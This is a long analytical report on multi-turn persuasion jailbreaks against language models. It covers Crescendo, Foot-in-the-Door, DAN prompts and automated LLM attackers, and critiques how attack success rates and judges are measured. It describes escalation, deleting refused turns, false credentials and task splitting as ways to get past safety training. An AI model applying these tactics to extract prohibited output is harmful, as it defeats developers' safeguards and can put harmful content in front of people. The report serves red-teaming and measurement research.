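# Multi-turn persuasion attacks tailored to a language model's training and deployment

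## What counts as a persuasion attack on a language model

A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks consist of characters that make no sense to a reader. Others read like ordinary conversation, in which the attacker claims a profession, cites an expert, tells a sad story, or makes gradually larger requests. Multi-turn persuasion attacks are of this second kind. The attacker spreads the attempt over several turns and chooses tactics to suit the model under attack, called the target model. The attacker can be a person or a program, often a second language model.

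### How a chat model arrives at a reply

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible word fragment is to come next. The software around the model picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different replies.

A raw language model will continue any text. To make a chatbot, OpenAI trained its models further on conversations formatted as lists of messages, as it explained in the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2024). Each message is labeled with its author, and the model writes only the assistant's messages.

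That list of messages is the transcript. The model itself retains nothing from one turn (a message and its reply) to the next, so it has to receive the whole transcript again each time. Anthropic explains this to programmers in its developer documentation: the standard interface to its Claude models is stateless, and every request must carry the full history. A feature now in beta lets Anthropic store the thread for a few minutes, so that the programmer sends only the new message. That changes who keeps the transcript, but the reply still depends on it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a preprint that compares multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, write the arrangement as

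r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

Here M is the target model, q_t is the message at turn t, r_t is the reply, and H_{t−1} is every earlier message and reply. If the same message gets a refusal at turn one and an answer at turn five, either chance or the text in H made the difference, and a persuader can influence only the text.

The company that deploys a model usually places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives a harmless example in which a company running an algebra tutor instructs the model to give a student hints and withhold the full solution. If the student asks for the solution anyway, the company's instruction takes precedence, within the limits of OpenAI's own rules.

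Unlike a system prompt, safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities. The developer adjusts them so that the model is likely to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. To do this, the developer needs to know which requests the model should refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or deploying company can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gives detailed instructions for building a bomb as its example of output that is never permitted. Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for Claude, and notes that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. What is prohibited therefore varies by company and by model.

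A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Training makes that reply probable, but other text in the transcript can make it less probable. OpenAI concedes that no training process covers every context, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. Companies add monitoring and other safeguards around the model partly for that reason.

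A judge reads the model's reply and decides whether the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the judge takes the harmful request and the reply and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the average of those verdicts. Zhang and colleagues test attacks on 159 harmful goals, so an attack that achieves 80 of them has a success rate of about 50%. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the rate normally measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. An attacker who achieves every goal scores 100%, even if each goal takes thirty messages.

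### Four conditions

An attempt is a multi-turn persuasion attack of the tailored kind when it meets four conditions:

1. The attacker seeks output that the developer trained the target model to refuse.
2. The messages work through meaning that a person could also follow.
3. The attempt runs over several turns of one conversation.
4. The attacker chooses tactics for this particular target model.

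A persuasion attack must seek prohibited output, a requirement that published tests have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" requests, which Chu and colleagues had used in a large comparison of jailbreaks, against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one request. Seven were borderline, and the other two were allowed, so a model that answers those two has not been persuaded to break the policy.

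The condition about meaning excludes attacks that exploit the model as a machine. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, sorted earlier attacks by whether they treat the model as an algorithm to feed with gibberish or ciphers, or as an instruction follower to assign a role. They added a third category, which treats the model as a human-like communicator open to appeals and arguments. The condition as worded includes role-play, because a person can also follow a role-play instruction, whereas Zeng and colleagues would exclude it. Either version is a condition on the messages and does not require the model to have beliefs or feelings. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose preprint *PsychJail* builds an attacker from human persuasion tactics, say their approach also needs no strong claim that the model has beliefs or feelings.

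Spreading a persuasion attempt over several turns can help disguise it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who splits the objective across messages that each look benign, then ends with a question that might seem harmless on its own because its unsafe meaning depends on the earlier dialogue.

### Tailoring and adaptation

Tailoring an attack to a language model means choosing tactics before the conversation begins, based on what the attacker knows about the model, such as its training, its published rules or its system prompt. Adapting the attack means changing tactics in response to the model's replies. Similarly, a customer might read a shop's returns policy before going in and plan a story to suit it, then change the story after noticing the clerk's doubts.

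The notation of Zhang and colleagues makes the gap between the two visible. They distinguish attacks that plan all their messages in advance from attacks that write each message as the conversation goes:

planned in advance: Q ~ G(π, x)

written as it goes: q_t ~ G(π, x, H_{t−1}, e_{<t})

G generates the messages, π is the strategy, x is the harmful goal, Q is the complete sequence of messages, and e_{<t} is the judge's verdicts on earlier replies. Adaptation enters the second line through H and e. Tailoring would make π depend on the target model M, but neither line includes that dependence. The attacker in this formulation sees only the model's replies, not its weights or system prompt, so it can adapt very well without tailoring anything. A fixed script that someone wrote for one model after studying its published rules is tailored but does not adapt.

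The distinction between adaptation and tailoring can blur in practice. Feng and colleagues argue that a fixed template sets the tactic before any contact with the target, and that nobody knows beforehand which tactic will succeed against which model. They propose an attacker that learns from many complete conversations. If those conversations were with the target itself, the attacker starts the next one with information about that target, so its adaptation has become tailoring.

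Either route satisfies the fourth condition, but they require different evidence. An adaptive attacker's success does not show that knowing the target beforehand would have helped. A developer deciding how much to publish about its models needs to know whether such knowledge helps attackers.

### Five test cases

| Case | Prohibited output | Meaning a person could follow | Several turns | Tactics chosen for this target |
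|---|---|---|---|---|
| An encoded string | Yes | No | Not usually | Possibly |
| A false credential | Depends on the developer's rule | Yes | Only if the attacker builds it up | Possibly |
| A harmful task split into harmless questions | Depends on where the pieces come together | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| The same request sent fifty times | Yes | The request yes, the repetition no | No | No |
| A true fact that makes a request legitimate | No | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

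A jailbreak can be tailored to a model without being a persuasion attack. Suppose an attacker converts a harmful request into Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, because the target model decodes it fluently. The decoded text is the plain request, with no new reason to grant it. If the model complies, it does so because its safety training did not carry over to text in that form.

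Claiming a false credential is persuasion in the everyday sense. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, draws on Zeng and colleagues in listing appeals to real or fabricated authority among its persuasion techniques. One sentence claiming to be a nurse is a single-turn attempt, but it becomes part of a multi-turn attack when the attacker builds up the role over a conversation. Whether it is a jailbreak depends on the developer's rule. If no profession is supposed to unlock the output, a false claim that unlocks it is a jailbreak because it has overcome the model's training. If the developer has decided that the model should take such claims at face value, the lie is misuse and the rule may be a bad one, but the model did what its developer intended. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rule has to work even when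 users know it, so a model should trust a supposed nurse only on signals that are hard to fake. The post would accept a long chat history in which the user credibly comes across as a nurse, but a patient attacker would build such a history.

The split task is the hardest case to classify because it has two versions. In the first, the attacker asks a series of innocent questions and then has the model combine the answers into something it should have refused to produce. This version falls within the report's subject if the attacker chose that route with the target model in mind, because the conversation led up to a prohibited reply. In the second, the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. The model never gives a reply that its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker hasn't persuaded it of anything. Zhang and colleagues allow for judges that score a single reply and judges that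 score the whole conversation, and only the second kind could detect the harm in a set of answers that are each unobjectionable.

Sending the same request fifty times, each time in a new conversation, relies on chance. If each try independently has a one in a hundred chance of success, fifty tries give at least one success just under 40% of the time (1 − 0.99^50). Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 unaltered requests on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model from Meta, at a setting that makes unlikely continuations more frequent. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the fifty replies counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for single tries at the same requests, but with a different judge, so the comparison is rough. Neither figure involved any tactic. Repeating a request fifty times within one conversation would be different, because the transcript would contain the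 earlier requests, which could work like nagging.

A model ought to change its reply when a user tells it something true that bears on the request. In OpenAI's 2024 example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The good reply lists some common ones, and the bad reply is a refusal. Like a persuasion attack, the shopkeeper's message works through its meaning, and a longer explanation could take several turns. But the output is not prohibited, so the message is not an attack and the model has not failed by answering. A model that ignored such information would be useless to people with ordinary reasons for asking. However, a thief can type the same sentence. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the model can rely only on the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. A true fact and a false credential can be indistinguishable from the text alone, and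 a test that counts every changed answer as a successful attack will count some good replies as failures.

### From "DAN" to programs that choose tactics

People began trading jailbreaks almost as soon as ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The best known was "DAN", for "Do Anything Now", a role-play prompt that told the chatbot to act as a character without its usual rules. CNBC covered it in February 2023, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of 92 people writing jailbreaks, cites that report. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and found five that succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A "DAN" prompt seeks prohibited output in readable language, but users copy it from each other and send it as a single message, without building on earlier conversation. In January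 2024 Zeng and colleagues moved from prompts traded by users to a list of 40 persuasion tactics from social science, still applied one message at a time. Crescendo and other multi-turn methods spread the attempt over a gradually escalating conversation. The work from before 2025 is now dated because it tested models that their makers have long since replaced. Later studies turned to the differences between target models. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) examined how susceptibility to principles of persuasion varies from model to model, and in August 2026 Feng and colleagues presented an attacker that names a tactic at each turn, reacts to the reply and learns which sequences succeed. They claim to be the first to combine all of this in one program.

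## How the attacks are tested and what a success rate measures

To measure how often persuasion works on a model, a tester can have people write the messages, replay recorded conversations, or use a second language model as the attacker. A program can improve that attacker by search or training. The success rate depends on which of these methods the tester used, how many attempts the attacker got, and who judged the replies.

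### Human red teams

A red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red teamers attack a small Llama 3 model from Meta, protected by each of four experimental defenses in turn. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services.

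Human red teamers produced the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset, which contains 537 conversations with 2,912 attacker messages. One red teamer had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the answer was only partial, another red teamer started again from scratch. A reviewer then checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, another red teamer made a new attempt and another reviewer checked it. OpenAI's GPT-4o then screened the successes that reviewers had approved.

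The human red teamers succeeded on between 51.7% and 87.9% of 240 harmful requests, depending on the defense. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on three of the defenses and counted a request as achieved if any of the six achieved it. The resulting success rates were 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%. The humans had several turns and the automated attacks had one, so the gap could come from the people, the turns, or both. Li and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually over multiple turns, was the obvious alternative to compare with the humans, but its code was not yet available.

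Because MHJ contains only successful attacks, it can't be used to calculate how often a tactic works. Red teamers labeled the main tactic of each conversation, so a reader can count how often a tactic appears among the successes.

Human testers can find tactics that nobody thought to program, but they are slow (the average successful attempt took between 13 and 17 minutes). They can also only use what they know, so if one team fails to break a model, a better informed team might still succeed.

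### Recorded conversations

Replaying a recorded conversation takes little effort and gives every model the same messages, so recordings are good for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse. They can also isolate one feature of an attack. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) presented the same content in one turn or in several, and for some models, success differed by as much as 50% between the two formats.

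Recorded attack messages do not adapt to the new model's replies. If the model refuses at turn two, the recorded message at turn three continues as though the model had agreed. A low success rate then shows only that these particular conversations fail on this model, and an attacker who responded to the refusal might have done better. A developer can also train a model on a published set of conversations, after which the set measures little except the effect of that training.

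Success rates also depend on how researchers assembled the test set. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that the advantage of multi-turn over single-turn attacks grows with the number of turns. It groups its multi-turn conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, while a separate program wrote the single-turn attacks for the same goals. This could widen the gap, both because the long conversations had already succeeded against some model and because the two kinds of attack came from different sources.

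*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, replaces the fixed set of attacks with a language model that reads each reply and adapts its next message. The attacker's first message succeeded 0 to 1% of the time. The target sees each message as a new interaction, without the earlier ones, so any later success must come from the attacker's adaptation or its additional attempts. The benchmark therefore separates the attacker's learning from the target's accumulated context, which most tests mix together, but it doesn't test persuasion within one conversation.

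### A language model as the attacker

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used four reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, as attackers. Each attacker received general instructions to jailbreak a target and one of 70 harmful requests to pursue. It then talked to each of nine targets for ten turns, with no further human help. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also among the targets. Only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

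Their headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests reached the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, repeats the figure as an "overall success rate", which could be mistaken for the chance that a given attack works. The figures for individual models are more informative. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one of its nine targets on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to at least one attacker on 90% of the requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 2.86% (two requests).

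The choice of attacker mattered almost as much as the choice of target. When Qwen3 was the attacker, it often disclosed its tactics to the target, and it sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A developer who tested only with Qwen3 would conclude that nearly every model was safe.

Hagendorff and colleagues also sent each request directly, without persuasion, and the most compliant target gave a top-scoring reply to about 4% of the requests. The requests therefore rarely worked by themselves, but the comparison is uneven because a direct request got one message and the attackers got ten turns each. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, with Claude 4 Sonnet having the third-highest average harm score on direct requests but the lowest success rate in conversation.

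The attackers used flattery or built rapport in about 85% of cases, but that figure doesn't show that flattery helped. Their instructions had already suggested most of the tactics they used, so calling the attackers "autonomous" overstates how much they invented.

### How much the attacker's ability matters

A model can be a bad attacker because it lacks skill or because its own safety training holds it back. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes withdrew from a conversation once it recognized that it had jailbroken its target. To avoid the second problem, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 openly available models before using them as attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They then tested more than 600 pairings of these attackers with 29 targets. One of the researchers works at Cisco, which sells AI security products.

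They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. The better an attacker's exam score, the more often it succeeded on average, and the relation was close to a straight line. Better targets were harder to attack. For a single target, Panfilov and colleagues modeled the success rate from the gap between the two scores:

logit(success rate) = k · [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

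Here a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and the target as fractions, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, which keeps the predicted rate between 0% and 100%. The median fit across the targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, the formula predicts success on about 31% of goals when attacker and target both score 0.62. The prediction rises to 68% if the attacker scores 0.80 and the target 0.62, and falls to 9% if those scores are swapped.

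From this they forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a person as an attacker with an exam score of 0.898. I would not put much weight on the forecast, because an exam score is a poor description of someone who persuades people for a living.

The exam is only a proxy for persuasive skill. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social science questions. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that psychological insight helps, but note that the correlation does not establish a cause.

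Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than the formula predicts, probably because of how Meta had trained them, so safety training can outweigh a gap in ability. Three of the four attack methods in the study were single-turn, so the curve describes jailbreaking by language models in general, and it is less certain how well it applies to multi-turn persuasion.

### Attackers that search or train

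An attacker that searches tries many messages or whole conversations and keeps the promising ones. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning gets a reward for each success, and the training adjusts its weights so that it succeeds more often. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes trained attackers with only one billion weights that succeeded against much larger models, a result that an exam score would not have predicted. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their formula may miss such attackers, and add that an attacker trained against one model often works poorly against newer ones.

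These methods are the best way to show that a weakness exists, since one confirmed success is enough, but they don't reliably show how often an ordinary user would find it. Panfilov and colleagues, for instance, count a goal as achieved if any of up to 25 replies is harmful. Under that rule, the quality of the judge guiding the attacker made almost no difference. When the attacker had to commit to its top-ranked message, a better judge raised the success rate because the judge picked better messages.

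### Attacks compared at equal query budgets

A query budget is the number of messages, restarts and strategies that an attacker may use for one goal. Panfilov and colleagues compared Crescendo with two single-turn methods that repeatedly revise their message, giving all three the same budget. Crescendo did worse overall but better on the more robust targets. They suspect that its original results were due to the strong model that played the attacker.

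Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to make such comparisons among multi-turn attacks. They ran five of them under each attack's original settings, with up to 50 messages to the target. Then they allowed every attack at most ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree that the attack had worked. The results for GPT-4o, as percentages of 159 harmful goals, were:

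| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Equal budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first because the success rates of the attacks above it fell, not because its own improved. ActorBreaker lost about half its successes when it could no longer start over with a new approach. Foot-in-the-Door, which begins with small requests and enlarges them, kept most of its successes on the smaller budget but then lost most of those under the stricter judging.

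Small differences in the table could be due to chance, which can move a success rate near 75% by about seven points either way when only 159 goals are tested. This may be why Crescendo seems to do better with fewer messages. On GPT-5 under the strictest conditions, XTeaming succeeded on 25.2% of goals and Crescendo on 18.3%, but that difference is only 11 goals, too few to settle which attack is better.

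Zhang and colleagues next swapped parts between the attacks. The part that writes the messages made the most difference, and Crescendo's was the best. They combined it with XTeaming's rules for revising a failed message and for deciding when to retry or start over, and called the result CrescendoX. It had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 target models. This test used a single judge, so its absolute success rates are less reliable than those in the strictest column of the table.

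CrescendoX adapts to the target's replies, but nobody tailored its strategy to each of the 21 models beforehand. Crescendo's single strategy, run repeatedly with some randomness, did about as well in the end as XTeaming's list of different strategies. To support a claim that tailoring helps, a tailored attack has to beat a strong general attack with the same budget.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

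Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models whose weights are not public, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both researchers work for Cisco, which describes the findings as input for products such as Cisco AI Defense. The company has a commercial reason to show that models need outside protection, but that does not make the numbers wrong.

Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn part consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or roughly 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Some of the results, in percent:

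| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

The success rates in the multi-turn column are percentages of attacks, not conversations, and a conversation contains about 4.8 attacks on average. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is 7.89%. If the attacks succeeded independently, about a third of the conversations would contain at least one success. If the successes clustered in a few conversations, the share could be close to 8%. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the report's error margins, which are calculated as if each attack were a separate trial, are probably too narrow.

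The ranking changes a great deal between the columns. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning look equally weak on single prompts, but Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models and Grok has the highest. However, the gap between the columns does not measure what extra turns add. An attacker with several turns can open with the best single message, so extra turns alone should not make an attack less successful, but all three Nova models had multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points below their single-turn rates. The two parts of the test must differ in their requests, tactics or way of counting, and those differences affect the other models' gaps too.

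The "DAN" prompts that users traded in 2023 were single messages, and many of them worked. Chang therefore goes too far in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* by saying that single-turn scores show how a model performs in scenarios that attackers don't use.

The comparison between the two Grok settings is easier to interpret because the model and the test stayed the same. Turning reasoning on cut multi-turn success from 88.30% to 43.47%, and single-turn success by about ten points. This may be because the model uses its reasoning to notice where a conversation is heading, but the study did not test that. Results from one model also cannot show that reasoning protects models in general.

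Success rates varied less by tactic than by model. Across all 15 models, role-play succeeded most often, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation least often, at 20.04%. Within each of the five groups of tactics, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. The figures for particular subjects are much less reliable, since most are based on five attacks per model.

Conley and Chang tested the models without added system prompts or filters, so the results do not describe finished products. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who present Cisco's public leaderboard of such tests, note that testers cannot always exclude filters, because some cloud providers apply filters that a tester cannot switch off. Conley and Chang also took the success labels from Cisco's existing data and did not judge the replies again.

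### When the judge is wrong

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still inflate the measured success rate of a multi-turn attack. Suppose it wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and an attack counts as successful if the judge marks any reply in the conversation. If the errors are independent, a harmless ten-turn conversation has a 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, chance of being counted as a successful attack. With 50 replies, the number of messages that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their larger budget, the chance is just under 40%. A judge that reads only the last reply would wrongly count only 1% of harmless conversations as successful attacks, but it would miss any harm in earlier replies.

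In practice, a judge's errors are correlated. A judge that misclassifies one reply about chemistry will probably misclassify the next, so fewer conversations contain an error than if the errors were independent. The example still shows why a longer conversation or a larger budget needs a more accurate judge.

The results of Hagendorff and colleagues allow a rough check on the judges' error rate. Claude 4 Sonnet gave 40 replies for each request, ten to each of four attackers. If the judges had wrongly given top scores to 1% of replies, with independent errors, about a third of the requests would have had a false success. They recorded top scores on only 2.86% of requests, so false top scores must have been much rarer than 1% for this target, or heavily clustered. However, half of Claude's replies were refusals, which are easy to judge. The judges had more trouble elsewhere, and their agreement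 was only moderate by one standard measure that corrects for chance.

Requiring several judges to agree reduces false successes but can also exclude real ones. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate falls from 79.3% with its own judge to 17.6% when three judges must agree, so its own judge was probably too lenient. The 17.6% figure may be too low, however, because a rejection by the strictest judge is enough to exclude a real success.

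### Compliance and usable harm

A judge can tell whether a reply looks like what the attacker asked for, but most success rates do not measure whether anyone could use the reply to do harm. Cisco's single-turn prompts include requests for profanity as well as hate speech, and a success on either counts the same.

A model can give harmful information even when it adds a disclaimer or refuses a request. In the test by Hagendorff and colleagues, Grok 3 added a disclaimer to about 60% of its replies, for example that the text was fictional or educational, but harmful content could still follow. Zhang and colleagues note that a model can refuse the final request after already giving away useful information. Hagendorff and colleagues asked for guidance that a layperson could follow, which is a stricter standard than compliance, but their judges were language models that read the text and could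 not try out the instructions.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy because graders could compare each reply with a known answer. The study used 43 biology questions from a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help with both research and weapons, and a model whose developers had tried to remove that knowledge. The red teamers had no technical background in the subject and found 30 minutes too short, so they worked without a time limit, for 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to 51.2% of the questions. However, a person who has the correct answer to an exam question is still far from being able to do anything dangerous with it.

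Panfilov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the real-world harm from jailbroken models was "rather limited", if there was any. They also cite work in which weaker models often complied but lacked the skill to produce anything harmful. A more capable model can therefore pose a much greater risk than a weaker one with the same success rate.

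## What a staged conversation adds to a single request

Staging a request means spreading it over several messages, in an order meant to make the model more likely to grant the last one. Staged attacks often have higher success rates than single requests, and at least four effects could explain the difference.

In a staged conversation, each message asks for only slightly more than the last, so it looks mild by comparison. The model's replies also become part of the transcript, and a language model tends to produce more of whatever the text already contains. No single message states the harmful intent, so a model that reacts to the wording of individual messages has little to react to. After a refusal, the attacker can reword the request or go back a step.

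Contrast, continuation and dispersal all depend on the text the model receives. Feedback depends on what the attacker learns, but it also gives the attacker another try, which can succeed by luck.

### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker opens with a harmless question about the general subject and approaches the goal in small steps. Each message refers to part of the model's last reply and asks for more of it, so the model writes most of the harmful material in the transcript. If the model refuses, the attacker deletes the refused message and tries a different one.

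Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of the earlier turns on Llama 2 70B with a mild example, a three-message conversation that ends with a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured the probability that the model would begin its reply with "Sure", which usually leads to compliance, or with "I", which usually leads to a refusal. The probability of compliance with the last request was 99.9% with both earlier turns in the transcript and 17.3% without the first turn. Because they took these probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from sampled replies, sampling chance cannot explain the difference.

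They then kept both earlier turns but changed the last message to name the type of word outright instead of referring back to it. The probability of compliance fell below 1%. The earlier turns therefore helped only when the last message was vague, which suggests dispersal at least as much as continuation.

A further test supports continuation. The researchers gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time, and compliance became more probable with each added sentence, except when the sentence included a reminder that the word is controversial. Compliance still became more probable when they removed the most influential sentence. The evidence comes from one conversation about swearing with a model from 2023, so it shows how much earlier turns can matter but can't establish how often they do. The test also used the first word of a reply as a proxy for the rest.

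### The foot-in-the-door jailbreak

*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack named after a finding from psychology that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. A second language model writes a series of requests, usually twelve, each a little more harmful than the one before, and a program sends them to the target model in order. When the target refuses, the program removes the refused request from the transcript and either inserts a smaller step or gets the target to revise its previous reply.

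Averaged over seven models, the attack succeeded on 94% of requests in one benchmark and 91% in another. The best single-turn method in the comparison reached 75% and 61%. Weng and colleagues allowed three attempts per request, and the attack used 16 messages on average. If the three attempts were independent, a 61% success rate per attempt would produce the 94%.

The result looks much weaker in a later test. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the attack one attempt per request and measured a 22.3% success rate on GPT-4.1 mini. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 53% of the time, so the number of attempts cannot explain the whole gap. The two studies also used different judges, target models and sets of requests, any of which could explain the rest.

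Weng and colleagues also ran the attack without its methods for handling refusals. Success fell from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B. Feedback clearly helps, although some of the benefit may come from the extra messages sent when handling refusals.

Their test of gradual escalation is more useful here because it holds the number of messages constant. They shortened successful conversations in two ways, keeping either the last few steps or the first few followed by a jump to the final request. The version with the jump did much worse. The number of attempts cannot explain that difference. Contrast could, but so could continuation, because the later steps bring more harmful text into the transcript. The model wrote that text when the earlier steps were still in the conversation.

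Weng and colleagues also scored how harmful each reply was. The average rose from 2.32 out of 5 on the lowest rung to 4.23 on the highest, which they took as a sign that the model's safety training weakens during the conversation. But the requests also became more harmful, so a model that answered all twelve equally willingly would show the same rise.

Finally, they gave one model complete transcripts of attacks on another. Transcripts from Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76% of requests with Mistral 7B and on 70% with GPT-4o mini. An attack can therefore succeed even when the target model did not write the replies in the transcript.

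### Crescendo inside the model

The same question came up in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of what happens inside a model during a Crescendo attack. The study examined Llama 3 8B and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to write something harmful.

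Each layer of a language model turns every word fragment into a list of numbers, called a representation, which has 4,096 numbers in these two models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes, small programs that sort representations into harmful and harmless, on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on data held back from training. That figure may be too high, because the researchers seem to have split the data by word fragment, in which case fragments of one reply could be in both the training data and the held-back data.

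They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final harmful reply fixed. They varied how many of the preceding turns the model received and measured the share of the reply's fragments that the probe classed as harmful. The share tended to fall as they added turns, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn. When they replaced the preceding conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share rose sharply. Since the reply was identical each time, the difference must come from the text before it.

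Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two variations that help to separate the possible effects. In the first, they put the entire earlier conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The probe's results were nearly identical, and the models generally still complied. The models apparently treated their own earlier replies like the same words in a user's message, which fits the copied transcripts of Weng and colleagues. In the second, they hid the earlier replies from the model while it processed the last reply. The harmful share rose in some conversations, as expected from continuation, but barely changed in others, where the attacker's questions must have mattered more.

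Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each request lacks explicit harmful context, so the model keeps processing the conversation as harmless until it has written the harmful reply. This would explain why a defense built from single-turn examples works poorly against staged attacks. But the probe was also trained on single-turn examples, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be reacting to some other difference between those examples and long conversations. They also analyzed only successful attacks. If failed attacks and long harmless chats show the same shift, the shift does not explain why the model complied.

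### The retry argument

A skeptic can accept that earlier turns affect a reply and still doubt that they explain the published success rates. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker with several turns gets several chances at a harmful reply, including a new chance after each refusal.
2. Replies are partly random, so more chances raise the success rate even if no message is more persuasive than the one before.
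3. Comparisons often give multi-turn attacks more chances than single requests.
4. The reported gains may therefore be the result of retrying.

Zhang and colleagues similarly write that when one multi-turn attack outperforms another, the cause may be better messages, better rules for steering the conversation, or a larger search budget.

A short formula shows how much retrying could achieve. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

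1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.03, the chance that at least one of k = 9 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.97^9, or about 24%. Cisco's attack success rates for GPT-5.4 rise from 2.74% for single prompts to 24.68% for multi-turn attacks, which is close to what nine independent tries would produce without persuasion.

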